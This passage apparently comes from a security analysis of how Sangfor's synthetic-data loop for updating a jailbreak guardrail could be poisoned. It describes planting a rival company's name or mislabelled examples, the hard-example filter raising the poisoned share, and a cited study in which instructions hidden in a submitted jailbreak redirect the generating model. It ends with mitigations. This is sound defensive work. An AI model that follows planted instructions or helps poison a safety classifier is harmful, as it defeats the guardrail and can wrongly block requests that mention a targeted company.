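The check probably works against crude attacks. With two hours for 30 examples, staff can spend up to four minutes on each, which is enough to notice a harmless request among the harmful ones. They could more easily miss an irrelevant detail that correctly labelled examples share. For instance, an attacker might send real requests for gambling advice that all mention a rival company.

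Generating synthetic examples would also spread this detail to many more examples. Half of the 4,000 synthetic examples are harmful, so each of the 30 originals leads to about 67 of them on average. If 3 originals mention the rival and the language models include the name in the same share of their harmful examples, about 200 of those examples will contain it.

The harm from this depends on the type of threat. For a new jailbreak technique, Sangfor's system extracts the style of the examples and applies it to plain requests that staff have already labelled. It also rewrites harmless requests in that style, so a planted quirk of style should appear in both harmful and harmless examples and have little effect on what the guardrail learns. For a new kind of harmful content, the system imitates the examples more directly. It also writes harmless requests on the same subject, but if these leave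 out the rival's name, the guardrail may learn to block requests that mention the rival.

The automated label check might not catch a planted error, because it relies on the same description used to write the examples. If an attacker tricked staff into drawing the line between harmful and harmless in the wrong place, the system would write mislabelled examples and then approve them.

The next step could make matters worse because it keeps every example that the current guardrail appears to get wrong. Suppose 200 of the 4,000 examples are harmless requests mislabelled as harmful, and the current guardrail correctly classifies them as harmless. The system counts these classifications as mistakes and keeps all 200 examples, while discarding many easy ones. If 2,740 examples remain, the mislabelled share rises from 5% to 7.3%.

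The final test would probably reveal widespread damage, since it uses live traffic separate from the original 30 examples, but it might miss harm to one company whose name rarely appears in the test.

*Rapid Poison* provides experimental evidence that loops of this kind are vulnerable, although it tested the Rapid Response method rather than Sangfor's system. The attacker hides instructions in a submitted jailbreak, and the language model that writes the variants follows them. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the worst attacks made the guardrail flag every harmless prompt with a chosen feature, or miss 96% of the jailbreaks that contained a chosen trigger. One attack exploited the absence of a concept from the unsafe examples. The guardrail can learn to treat such a concept as a sign of safety, so correct labels offer little protection.

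Synthetic data doesn't always spread poison. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found that less than 0.1% of the text written by poisoned language models contained the planted content. The attackers in that study could not choose the prompts that produced the text. In Rapid Response, an attacker's jailbreak becomes part of the prompt, so the attacker has much more influence over the generated text.

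Before training, an operator can reduce the risk by requiring the original examples to come from several unconnected sources, and by checking whether any name or phrase is much more common among the harmful variants than the harmless ones. If one is, the operator can add harmless examples that contain it. Somebody who didn't help choose the originals can also read 100 random variants in about 50 minutes. If 5% of all the variants are mislabelled, the sample has a 99% chance of including at least one of the mislabelled ones.

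The operator should also record which original each variant came from. If an analyst later finds that an original was planted, the operator can delete all its variants and train again. This is easier if each training run starts from the original language model, as Sangfor's does.

A temporary rule gives the operator time for these checks. If it stops 150 of a campaign's 200 daily messages, delaying the new version by a day lets about 50 more through, compared with almost 200 without the rule.
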